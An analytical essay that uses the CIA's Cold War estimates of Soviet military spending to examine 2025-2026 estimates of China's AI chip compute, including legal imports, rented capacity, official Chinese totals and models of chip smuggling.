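In a 1975 paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's director of net assessment, distinguished two uses for spending totals. One was "sizing", or comparing the two military efforts, which analysts can do with any set of prices as long as they apply the same prices to both sides. The other was measuring the "burden", or how much a country gives up to pay for its forces, which requires that country's own prices.

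In an invented example, two countries buy only soldiers and aircraft. In West, a soldier costs $20,000 a year and an aircraft costs $10 million. In East, a soldier costs 2,000 roubles a year and an aircraft costs 8 million roubles.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 4 million | 2 million |
| Aircraft bought in the year | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Total at West's prices | $90 billion | $70 billion |
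| Total at East's prices | 16 billion roubles | 28 billion roubles |

East's military spending is 29% higher than West's when measured in dollars, but West's is 75% higher when measured in roubles. Both totals are correct. Each country buys more of what is cheap at home, so its spending looks larger at the other country's prices.

Suppose an analyst in West learns that East really pays 24 million roubles for an aircraft. The analyst's rouble total for East doubles to 32 billion, although East has no more aircraft than before, and the dollar total stays at $90 billion.

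The CIA's dollar comparisons tended to overstate Soviet military spending relative to American spending. *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put the Soviet effort in 1976 at about $120 billion, a third more than the United States spent. It valued Soviet conscripts at American rates of pay, so an American pay rise increased the estimated cost of the Soviet army. The economist Franklyn Holzman criticised the agency for years over this kind of bias. The CIA accepted that Soviet planners would have chosen a different, cheaper mix of forces if they had faced American prices, but it kept publishing the comparison. Defence Secretary Harold Brown wrote in 1977 that the dollar estimates were the best single measure of the two efforts.

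### The 1976 revision

For years, the CIA's rouble and dollar estimates of Soviet military spending seemed inconsistent. The CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967) put Soviet military and space spending at 20.4 billion roubles, or about $56 billion. That was roughly what the United States spent, excluding the war in Vietnam. The Soviet economy was less than half the size of the American one, so one would expect the Soviet share of output to be about twice as high. The CIA's rouble figures made the two shares roughly equal, which the CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* describes as the "GNP paradox". Both estimates could be true only if weapons were much cheaper, relative to other goods, in the Soviet Union than in the United States.

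In September 1975 Marshall wrote that defence probably took 10 to 20% of Soviet GNP, compared with 6 to 8% in the CIA's studies. Soviet officials set prices by decree, so a low price did not show that a weapon was cheap to make. Factories that made both military and civilian goods reportedly divided their overheads according to labour costs. Because weapons took more machinery and less labour, this method charged part of their cost to civilian goods. The defence budget also left out some military training, including the wages of up to 100,000 instructors who prepared Soviet teenagers for service.

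Eight months later the CIA came round to much the same view. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, gives the figures before and after, in constant 1970 prices:

| | Estimate in 1975 | Estimate in May 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970 | 29 billion roubles | 40–50 billion |
| Spending in 1975 | 34 billion roubles | 55–60 billion |
| Growth per year | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of GNP | under 8% | 11–13% |

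About 90% of the increase in the estimate came from a new understanding of rouble prices and costs, and the rest from larger programmes. If the new prices were right, the old estimate of 6 to 8% was about 0.6 times the true share.

The revision implied that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than the CIA had thought, and that the same forces cost the country more. This was arguably good news for the United States, but in Washington it mostly damaged trust in the estimates. A Senate staff member told a CIA advisory panel that senators complained about such large shifts. Noren points out that this happened just as better intelligence collection was making the count of Soviet forces more accurate.

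Some of the suspicion was reasonable. William Colby had told a congressional subcommittee that weapons and military construction took about 20% of Soviet defence spending in 1972. After the revision, the CIA put their share at about 40% since 1970. Because the estimate of total spending had also nearly doubled, the estimated cost of Soviet weapons had risen almost fourfold, a large increase to attribute to prices. The CIA had also obtained a secret Soviet figure of 50 billion roubles for 1970, far above its own estimate. It maintained that its work on prices would have led to the new estimate anyway, but Harrison reports that its critics never accepted this.

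### The procurement plateau

The CIA kept its new growth estimate only until 1983. Its *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) found growth of 4 to 5% a year from 1970 to 1976, and analysts expected it to continue. A 1981 study that drew on more than 40 research projects listed the weapons the Soviets were developing and concluded that spending would have to keep rising through the 1980s. Similar reasoning had earlier produced an estimate of 500 bombers from factory floor space.

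In 1983 the CIA announced that Soviet weapons purchases had been flat since 1976. Total spending had kept growing over those seven years, but perhaps by only 2% a year, according to Time's *The Soviets*. In 1986 the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency jointly moved the start of the slowdown back to 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. The CIA had therefore taken about nine years to notice the slowdown.

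The CIA badly misjudged the trend in Soviet military spending but never the level, because assuming 4% annual growth instead of 2% for seven years makes the total only about 15% too high. It corrected the trend as President Reagan's military build-up was gathering pace, and Noren writes that senior people in the CIA and the Department of Defense strongly resisted the correction. Analysts had rechecked their physical estimates before publishing, and the finding held up. A later draft argued that Soviet planners had deliberately built the slower growth into their five-year plan, but the CIA never issued it.

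William Lee, a former CIA analyst, thought the agency underestimated the growth in Soviet weapons purchases. In 1980 he claimed that they had grown by 14% a year since 1970, a rate that would nearly quadruple them in ten years. The Heritage Foundation's *The Reagan Defense Budget* used his figure to argue for more American spending. When a new tank cost twice as much as the old one, CIA analysts had to decide how much of the increase was inflation and how much paid for a better tank. Lee and the economist Steven Rosefielde argued that the agency attributed too much to inflation and so missed the improvement in Soviet weapons.

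### What came out afterwards

The CIA and its hawkish critics quarreled bitterly, and each suspected the other of bad faith. But Harrison's comparison shows that their estimates for 1980 were quite close.

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| DIA | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |
| Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, an independent scholar | 81.2 | 13.1% |
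| Soviet budget as restated in 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |

The restatement confirmed that the published budget was false. Yuri Masliukov, former head of the government commission for the arms industry, and a colleague later explained that officials had moved weapons purchases and military research into the civilian part of the budget. Compared with the restated figure, the CIA's estimate was off by a factor of 1.9, and the Stockholm institute's was almost exactly right.

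The restated budget understates the cost of Soviet defence because the defence ministry paid very low prices. By one estimate that Harrison cites, a defence rouble bought three to four times as much machinery as a civilian one. Steinberg asked statisticians and former arms managers in Moscow about such hidden costs in 1990 and 1991. He put the 1989 total at no more than 133 billion roubles, compared with the official 77 billion. That upper limit is about 14% of GNP, the bottom of the CIA's final range of 14 to 16% for 1960 to 1990.

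A much higher figure comes from a photocopied report, dated January 1981, that someone sent unsolicited to the economist Peter Wiles in 1991 or 1992. It puts defence spending in 1980 at 165.6 billion roubles, or 27% of GNP. If the report is genuine, the CIA's error factor was 0.57. Harrison is unsure whether it is, because the annual totals rise by exactly 6.36 billion roubles three years in a row and several of the main items are exact round percentages of the whole. He gave it 21 out of 40 points for authenticity.

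The CIA's figure for 1980 may have been about right, nearly twice the true figure, or little more than half of it. Opening more archives might not help much. Speer's ministry could record how many tanks Germany had built, but the Soviet Union had no record of what its tanks really cost, because officials set prices by decree.

### The same problem in chips

The choice of prices still affects comparisons of military budgets. The defence website War on the Rocks calculates that the United States spends ten times as much as Russia at market exchange rates, but about four times as much after adjusting for prices in each country.

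The H100-equivalent is a common unit for AI chips, as dollars were for weapons, but two chips with the same peak operations per second can differ in useful work. According to the think tank IFP, Nvidia's H100 and H200 contain the same logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The H200 is better at running models because it has six stacks of newer memory, compared with five stacks of older memory in the H100.

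The H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but it has fast memory and can outperform the H100 on some tasks. SemiAnalysis put it more than 20% ahead at serving models. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* compares the H20 with the best version of the H100, and the 28% comes from a single synthetic test.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the chip has to read the whole model from memory for each token. Suppose a model has 70 billion numbers, each stored in one byte. The H20 reads 4.0 trillion bytes a second, so it can write at most 57 tokens a second for one user. The H100 reads about 3.35 trillion, which limits it to 48. On the H20, reading the model takes 17.5 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic, about 140 billion operations, takes less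 than half a millisecond. Most of the H100's extra arithmetic units would therefore be idle.

The H20's 19% advantage in this calculation is close to the 20% in ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, which applies to small batches, when a chip serves few users at once. A chip that serves many users reads the model once for all of them, so arithmetic speed starts to matter. On the same rough figures, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous users, and at about 300 the H20 is back to 0.15 of an H100. Real systems also have to read each user's conversation from memory, so the H20 probably keeps its lead beyond 45 users.

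If the H20s in Zakaria's count of Chinese compute were valued by their speed at serving one user at a time, they would total about 1.8 million H100e instead of 224,000.

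## China's total AI compute

Those H20s are only part of China's total AI compute, which Zakaria and Corvino estimated in two ChinaTalk articles in spring 2026. In the first, Zakaria made a supply-side estimate by adding up every AI chip that China had bought, smuggled, made or rented. In the second, Corvino made a demand-side estimate by working out how many chips China's AI services and training runs would need. Both got about 2.8 million H100e, and they did not compare their work until both had finished.

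### Counting the chips

Zakaria's sum has four parts:

| Source of chips | H100e | 90% range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 7.0 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2.0 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3.0 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

The first three rows cover chips inside China, which total about 1.8 million H100e. The other million or so are in data centres abroad.

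Zakaria is most confident in the estimate of legal imports because the sellers are listed companies that publish accounts. Nvidia sold China about 198,000 A100s before the October 2022 controls, but each counts as less than a third of an H100. The A800 and H800, which Nvidia designed for China to get round those controls, added about 155,000 H100e in the following year. H20s, sold until April 2025, make up almost half of the row. Zakaria counts 32,500 of AMD's MI308X chips, but Tom's Hardware put AMD's sales in China at 160,000 cards in 2025 alone. If all of those were MI308Xs, the row would rise to about 547,000 H100e, which is still within the range.

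Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made row, about 701,000 H100e, and the main uncertainty is how many H100e each of its chips equals. Nine smaller makers supplied the rest. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, sold 470,000 chips, but they equal only 70,500 H100e. Zakaria estimated smuggled chips by adding a think tank's estimate for 2024 to a simulation for 2025.

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. That would be a 90% range only if all four errors always went the same way. If the errors were unrelated, a low estimate for smuggling would often offset a high one for rentals, and combining them as the square root of the sum of their squares would give roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. The middle would probably rise a little too, since the true smuggling and rental figures could be further above their estimates than below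 them. But the errors are probably at least partly related. For example, a company that can't get smuggled chips may rent more, and strong demand would push up both.

Some chips may also appear in two rows. If a Malaysian data centre buys servers for a Chinese client and later ships them to China, their chips could count as both rented and smuggled. The total could also rise, because Zakaria left out orders for Nvidia's H200 that were still waiting for approval. Licences for the H200 reportedly allow up to 75,000 chips per customer (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). Ten customers buying the maximum would add 750,000 H100e, more than all the legal imports so far.

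### Counting the work

Corvino first estimated that answering every request to Chinese AI services would take 237,000 H100e running around the clock. The largest share, about 50,000 H100e, serves companies that connect AI models to their own software. Chinese firms disclose little about this use, so Corvino started from OpenAI's statement that about 200 organisations each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 each used more than 10 billion. Those minimums add up to 290 trillion tokens. If an H100 handles 0.8 million tokens an hour, that takes 363 million chip-hours, or about 41,000 chips running all year. Corvino then added a guess for OpenAI's competitors and assumed that Chinese companies use about 40% as much as American ones.

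The 40% is a judgement, and Corvino would accept anything from 20,000 to 70,000 H100e for this item.

The speed of 0.8 million tokens an hour could matter even more, and Corvino does not seem to have used it throughout. The estimate allows only about 1,000 H100e for 300 million casual users at 1,000 tokens a day each, but at that speed they would need nearly 16,000. Both figures could be right, because casual questions may go to smaller models that run much faster. But if business requests ran as fast, they would need only about 3,000 H100e instead of 50,000.

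Two other large items have even less evidence behind them. Recommendation systems, which choose what people see in shopping and video apps, are assigned 30,000 H100e, though many of these systems run on other kinds of chip. Surveillance, military and industrial uses are assigned 45,000, the number Corvino is least confident in.

Training needs a separate calculation because a lab trains in bursts. Corvino raised DeepSeek's reported figure for training V3 by half, in case it was understated, and assumed a set of training runs at 20 organisations, including five state and military ones. Together with image, video and driving models, these runs would use 298 million H100e-hours a year, or about 70 times V3's adjusted figure. A training cluster that works for four months a year, and is busy 80% of that time, provides 2,336 hours per chip, so this work would need about 128,000 chips.

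The whole estimate then takes three lines:

inference chips = 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000

chips in use = 431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000

all chips = 558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The 55% allows for low demand at night and spare capacity for busy periods. The 20% allows for chips in transit, clusters that are still starting up and hardware held in reserve. Corvino chose 20% as the middle of a range of 10 to 30%, based on conversations and what others had proposed.

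The last step counts idle chips as working. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are working at a given moment, but the 558,000 includes inference chips that are idle 45% of the time and training chips that are idle for most of the year. On Corvino's own figures, only about 271,000 chips are working at an average moment, 237,000 on inference and 34,000 on training. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million H100e, half the published estimate. If the total were 2.8 million, fewer than 10% of China's chips would be working at an average moment.

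### Whether the agreement is evidence

Zakaria wrote that the agreement between the two estimates suggested they "may be on the right track". Neither analyst saw the other's number first, so neither tuned an estimate to fit the other's. Still, the agreement could easily be luck. Any total between 1.9 and 5.6 million would have matched some value in Corvino's range of 10 to 30%, and those limits span nearly all of Zakaria's range. If the demand-side answer had been equally likely to fall anywhere between them on a logarithmic scale, it would have landed within 10% of 2.8 million almost one time in five.

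The two estimates may not count the same chips. Zakaria's 2.8 million includes a million rented ones. Corvino's last step concerns chips that China has purchased, including some still in crates or waiting for a data centre, and companies rarely rent chips they can't yet use. If the demand-side figure covers only chips that China owns, it should be compared with 1.8 million, and is about 1.5 times as high. Closing that gap would require raising the 20% to 31%, just above the top of Corvino's range. However, the demand-side workload includes everything Chinese companies run, some of it on rented chips.

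Both estimates could also be wrong in ways that cancel out, as the supply and demand figures were in the American study of the German army in early 1942. The demand-side method is probably better at setting a minimum. If Corvino's workloads are about right, China cannot have access to much less than 558,000 H100e, but almost no one thought the total was much lower than that.

### Chips that China rents

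The rented chips are the largest part of Zakaria's total and, by Zakaria's account, the most uncertain. Zakaria estimated them with a simulation that gave a range to each cluster that Chinese companies are known to use abroad. The biggest unknown was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Zakaria also used tender documents and reports for sites in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered clusters. American air force analysts had doubled their count of Bisons for a similar reason. Some multiplier is clearly reasonable for rented chips, but there is little evidence for its size.

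King instead tried to set limits on how much compute Chinese companies rent. The upper limit starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that do not rent out compute leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American AI labs use leaves 11 million, and further deductions leave about 9 million that anyone could rent. The lower limit, 670,000, comes from deals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the truth is probably near it. Zakaria's total would fall to 2.5 million with the lower limit and rise to almost 11 million with the upper one, but the upper limit would require Chinese companies to be renting all the available compute in the world, which is absurd.

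Electric power gives another rough check. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) expect the data-centre capacity that large Chinese companies lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, which implies about 2 gigawatts now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts more than 15 million H100e worldwide, drawing over 10 gigawatts, or about 1.5 million per gigawatt before the power for servers and cooling. If servers and cooling double the power needed, 2 gigawatts could hold about 1.5 million H100e. That would suggest Zakaria's figure is, if anything, low, especially as Everlyn and colleagues leave out hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese firms rent from Western clouds. But some of the leased space is probably empty or full of ordinary servers, and they do not say how much.

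Sources also disagree about how useful the rented chips are. Zakaria thought that Chinese companies probably could not use them for large training runs because the data centres are too far away. But distance should not matter much, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data within the same site. A reader of the article made a similar objection. People in the data-centre business told the magazine Caijing (财经) that many Chinese AI companies train models abroad, where the best chips are, and run them at home, the reverse of what Zakaria expected (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*). In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, said that the Chinese lab Moonshot AI had trained its Kimi K3 model on a cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand. If training abroad is common, many of Corvino's 128,000 training chips are not in China.

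The American government did not know the total either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a US agency was only then mapping how Chinese AI firms rent Nvidia chips overseas, after Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. The November rule that restricts such rentals may improve the evidence. The Korean article *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) reports that overseas providers now need a licence to rent a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 H100s supply, and that existing providers have until February 2027 to get one or stop. Licence applications would give officials a list of customers, but the requirement would also give customers a reason to hide behind shell companies, so the list may be least complete for the customers officials most need to identify.

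### Epoch AI's totals

Epoch AI's figures for China are much lower than ChinaTalk's, mostly because they cover fewer chips. In early April 2026, Epoch AI attributed 5% of the world's AI compute to Chinese companies, or a little over 1 million H100e. That estimate includes only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. Zakaria's count for the same chips is 1.16 million H100e, but Zakaria took most of those numbers from Epoch AI, so the close match does little to confirm either estimate.

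Later that month Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e through 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute. That implies a total near 2 million. The same report says documented smuggling cases alone come to nearly 300,000 H100e, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. Legal and domestic chips must therefore be about 1.2 million H100e, and adding the 660,000 gives about 1.9 million. That sum excludes rented chips, so it should be compared with ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million rather than 2.8 million. Epoch AI's range for smuggling implies a total of 1.5 to 2.8 million.

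An older figure from Epoch AI still causes confusion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave China 15% of the computing performance in its dataset and the United States about 75%. In November 2025, *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) still gave 15% as China's share of global compute, five months before Epoch AI put it at 5%. China's share had been falling, but most of the drop probably comes from a change of method, from measuring its share of the large clusters researchers could identify to measuring its share of all leading chips sold.

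China's total is much larger when counted in chips instead of H100e. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts it at 4.6 million AI chips, compared with 14.3 million in the United States. Zakaria's lists of legal imports and Chinese-made chips add up to about 4.4 million, and smuggled chips add a few hundred thousand, which brings the total close to CSIS's count. The same chips are equivalent to only 1.8 million H100e. CSIS considers both totals less important than whether China can bring together enough chips for one lab to match American capabilities, and it thinks China has enough for training runs on about 100,000 chips.

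### China's own figures

Chinese officials also publish totals. A comment under the first ChinaTalk article quotes a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops, or 1,590 exaflops, at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second.

To convert this to H100e one has to know the precision of the operations, because a chip usually does half as many 16-bit operations a second as 8-bit ones. An H100 does about 1.98 petaflops at 8 bits and 0.99 at 16. The quoted figure does not come with a precision. Tao reports an official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025 and states that it is in 16-bit operations. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026), a Russian news report, gives later totals from two other government bodies. The conversions are as follows:

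| Date | Announced by | Exaflops | H100e if 16-bit | H100e if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | China Computing Power Conference | 788 | 0.8 million | – |
| End of 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | 1.6 million | 0.8 million |
| June 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,185 | 2.2 million | 1.1 million |
| July 2026 | Planning commission | over 2,450 | 2.5 million | 1.2 million |
| Target for 2030 | Industry ministry | 9,800 | 9.9 million | 5.0 million |

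The 16-bit column is very likely the right one. The industry ministry said the June 2026 total was 177% higher than a year earlier, which implies 789 exaflops in June 2025, almost the same as the 16-bit figure for that month. If the speech had used 8-bit operations, China would have added no compute in the second half of 2025 and then nearly tripled its stock in the next six months.

On this reading, officials counted 1.6 million H100e in China at the end of 2025, and Zakaria counted 1.8 million. Different methods seldom come so close, but it is hard to say what the official number covers. Operators have an obvious reason not to report smuggled chips. Without smuggled chips, Zakaria's figure falls to 1.4 million, below the official one. Old or weak chips that Zakaria did not list could explain the difference. It is also unclear whether officials include military computers, or chips that a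 data centre has received but not switched on.

The growth in the official total also seems oddly fast. It doubled between June and December 2025, adding about 800,000 H100e. Zakaria estimates that all the chips Chinese companies had ever made came to only 904,000, and smugglers brought in an estimated 312,000 in all of 2025, so new chips from those six months can hardly explain the whole increase. Some of it may come from H20s that arrived earlier but went into service late, or from data centres that officials had not counted before. According to Tao, the market research firm IDC had expected a total of 1,037 exaflops by the end of 2025, so the announced figure was about 50% above its forecast.

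Officials may also have a motive to overstate the country's compute. The industry ministry's five-year plan calls for 9,800 exaflops by 2030, and agencies responsible for meeting a target tend to count generously. China publishes its computing totals partly to boast, which was not true of the Soviet defence budget. Totals given in peak operations also don't show how much of the capacity is used, and ServerNews reports that some data centres in a national programme to move computing to western China have stood idle.

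### Later totals

IFP, a Washington think tank, published the fullest newer estimate in October 2026. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) gives IFP's total as 4.6 million H100e in 2026, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. Like Zakaria, IFP counted Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rentals. 정 adds that the 4.6 million is for the end of the year, and that rented chips make up about 24% of China's compute and smuggled ones about 22%. Subtracting the rented chips would leave about 3.5 million H100e inside China.

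If the official total keeps growing at 177% a year from July, it will reach about 3,750 exaflops, or 3.8 million H100e, by the end of December, the date of IFP's estimate. That is within 10% of IFP's number. The match also depends on the official figures being 16-bit and including smuggled chips. Without smuggled chips, IFP's estimate for China is only about 2.5 million H100e, and the official total would be 50% higher.

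IFP's estimate of the compute Chinese companies rent does not fit well with ChinaTalk's. IFP estimates about 1 million H100e for 2026 and projected 2.8 million for 2027 if earlier trends had continued, which the November rule now makes unlikely. Zakaria's estimate for ChinaTalk was already 1 million for 2025. If both were right, rentals would have barely grown in 2026 and then been on course to nearly triple in 2027. More likely, Zakaria's figure was too high or IFP's is too low, or perhaps both.

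The two estimators probably have different biases, so the 1.6-fold increase from 2.8 to 4.6 million is not a reliable measure of how much China's compute grew in 2026. The official series, though flawed, shows 2.8-fold growth in the year to June.

Corvino's demand-side model has had one test since spring. It projected that China would need about 5, 11 or 22 million H100e by the end of 2026 if its inference work grew twofold, fivefold or tenfold. Worldwide token use had been growing about fivefold a year, and Corvino saw no particular reason to think China was different. IFP's estimate of 4.6 million is below even the lowest projection. If that estimate is right and Chinese use did grow about fivefold, the chips must be doing far more work than the model assumes, either because software has become more efficient or because fewer chips are idle. The model's 20% would then have to be about 50%.

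## Smuggled chips

The estimate for smuggled chips has the widest range of any row in Zakaria's count, because everyone who handles them outside China has a reason to hide the trade. But dealers in China advertise for customers, since Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that the United States restricts. Estimators can therefore look for smuggling both where chips disappear from legal supply chains and where they are offered for sale in China.

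Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, describe a case that the news site The Information uncovered. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a shell company with its own website. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. Some weeks later the chips left for China.

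### Modelling the dealers

Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. They thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Nobody had counted the chips, so they multiplied quantities that reporters had at least glimpsed:

chips smuggled in a year = number of dealers × chips per dealer per month × 12

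The Wall Street Journal found about 70 online sellers and spoke to 25 of them. Some of the rest may have been fake, and other dealers may not advertise, so Grunewald and Fist used a range of 38 to 150 dealers. They assumed each dealer sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month. They combined the two ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from each. One draw might be 60 dealers each selling 300 chips a month, or 216,000 a year, and the next might be 110 dealers each selling 40 a month, or 52,800 a year.

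A reader can get close to the published result by hand. If each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its median is the square root of the low end times the high end:

√(38 × 150) ≈ 75 dealers

√(17 × 1,000) ≈ 130 chips a month

75 × 130 × 12 ≈ 117,000 chips

If the sales figures are a 95% range, as Epoch AI reads them, 90% of the results fall between about 19,000 and 750,000. Epoch AI gives 17,000 to 772,000 for the actual model. Nearly all of this spread comes from uncertainty about sales per dealer. Knowing the exact number of dealers would only narrow the range to about 21,000 to 650,000.

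The model also includes a second route, in which real cloud companies in Southeast Asia act as fronts. It assumes one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40 to 99% of them on to China. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that dealers were the only major route in 2024, a 20% chance that smugglers used both routes, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. The second route probably explains most of the difference between 117,000 and 140,000.

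The weakest input is the number of chips each dealer sells. Press reports implied an average of about 200 a year, which Grunewald and Fist used as the bottom of their range. Their middle figure is nearly eight times higher. They had some reason to go higher, since reporters had heard of single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and the biggest smugglers are probably good at avoiding reporters. Still, 75 dealers selling 200 chips each would sell only 15,000, so most of the 140,000 is inferred. Grunewald and Fist also admit that they probably underestimated how hard smuggling is, because they concentrated on the ways it could succeed.

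As a check, they searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for single cards. Sellers who stated their stock had an average of 1,200 chips in servers or 400 as cards. If every listing had the average stock, about 98,000 chips were on sale in December 2024. This is weak support, because only some sellers on one forum gave a stock figure and some of the listings were probably fake.

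### Starting from known cases

In April 2026 Epoch AI added up the cases that prosecutors or journalists had described and reached a total of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), by the end of 2025. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the H100e total. In the larger one, prosecutors accuse people connected to the American server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites, so Epoch AI lists the other 50,000, or 111,000 H100e, as missing.

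The Supermicro and Megaspeed entries may both be too high. Prosecutors allege that most of the Supermicro servers went to China, but the only shipments they explicitly say arrived there were worth $510 million. Megaspeed's missing chips could be outside China. The model therefore uses a range of $1.25 to $2.5 billion for the Supermicro servers and 0 to 50,000 for the Megaspeed chips. At the low end of both ranges, the list totals about 100,000 H100e.

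Epoch AI's diversion model scales up from this list:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that is true and reached China ÷ share of smuggling that investigators have detected

The median detection rate is about 25% (range 10 to 80%), and the model's estimate is 530,000 H100e (range 180,000 to 1.6 million). Together these imply about 130,000 detected H100e, so the discounts for doubtful cases evidently cut the list by more than half. For the same count, a 10% detection rate would give 1.3 million H100e and an 80% rate about 160,000, so the detection rate accounts for most of the estimate's range.

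No one has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI borrowed the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers these better guides than drug smuggling because catching a chip smuggler once can expose years of earlier shipments. But applying a 25% rate to schemes of every size implies that about three as large as Supermicro's remain undiscovered. Big schemes are probably easier to find than small ones, and if so, the model overstates the total. The model could also understate the total, because investigators may know of schemes they have not yet made public.

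The resale model estimates the same quantity from the Chinese side, multiplying the number of dealers by sales per dealer as Grunewald and Fist did. For 2025 it widens the range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200, because journalists reported less on them that year. It also raises the upper limit on sales for April to July 2025, when the United States had banned the H20 and the Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of chips. One reseller handled nearly $400 million. The model then adds about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own smuggling instead of using the open market.

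Grunewald and Fist drew a single sales average for all dealers, so in any one draw every dealer was large or every dealer was small, which makes the range too wide. Varying each dealer's sales independently would make the range far too narrow, because large and small dealers would cancel out. Epoch AI changed the model so that dealers share the ups and downs of the market but also differ from one another. It estimated 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

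It then averaged the draws from the two models, giving more weight to diversion, which produced its published median of 660,000 and range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The bottom of this range is higher than the bottom of either model's range. That is justified only if the two models' errors are unrelated, but both models use some of the same press reports. An analyst unsure which model to believe could instead pick one at random for each draw, which would give a range of about 200,000 to about 2 million.

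Epoch AI says the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, although its diversion model alone implies about a one in five chance that it is below that.

### The Supermicro case

The Department of Justice unsealed the Supermicro indictment on 19 March 2026, naming the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two other men, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). Before the indictment, Zakaria's simulation for ChinaTalk gave a median of 240,000 H100e smuggled in 2025. After Zakaria raised its lower bound to account for the case, the median rose to 312,000, with a range of 176,000 to 565,000.

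The increase of 72,000 is about half of what Epoch AI attributes to the whole scheme. If the simulation had fully allowed for undiscovered schemes, chips would mostly have moved from the unknown part of the total to the known part after the indictment, and the median would have changed less. So the earlier range was probably too low, and perhaps too narrow. The new range could have the same problems, because it still depends on which schemes have been discovered.

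In their model, Grunewald and Fist gave smuggling through large front companies only a one in five chance for 2024, but the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases both fit that route. According to Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), the unnamed buyer in the Supermicro case is a Bangkok firm at the centre of Thailand's national AI effort, and American officials suspect that Alibaba was one of the final customers.

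News of smuggling mostly pushes estimates upward. An indictment can raise a median overnight, but nobody announces a search that found no smugglers. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and their later median for that year was eleven times as high. Today's medians aren't necessarily too low, though, because modellers who expect more discoveries may allow for too many.

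Here are the three estimates in H100e, using Epoch AI's conversions:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |

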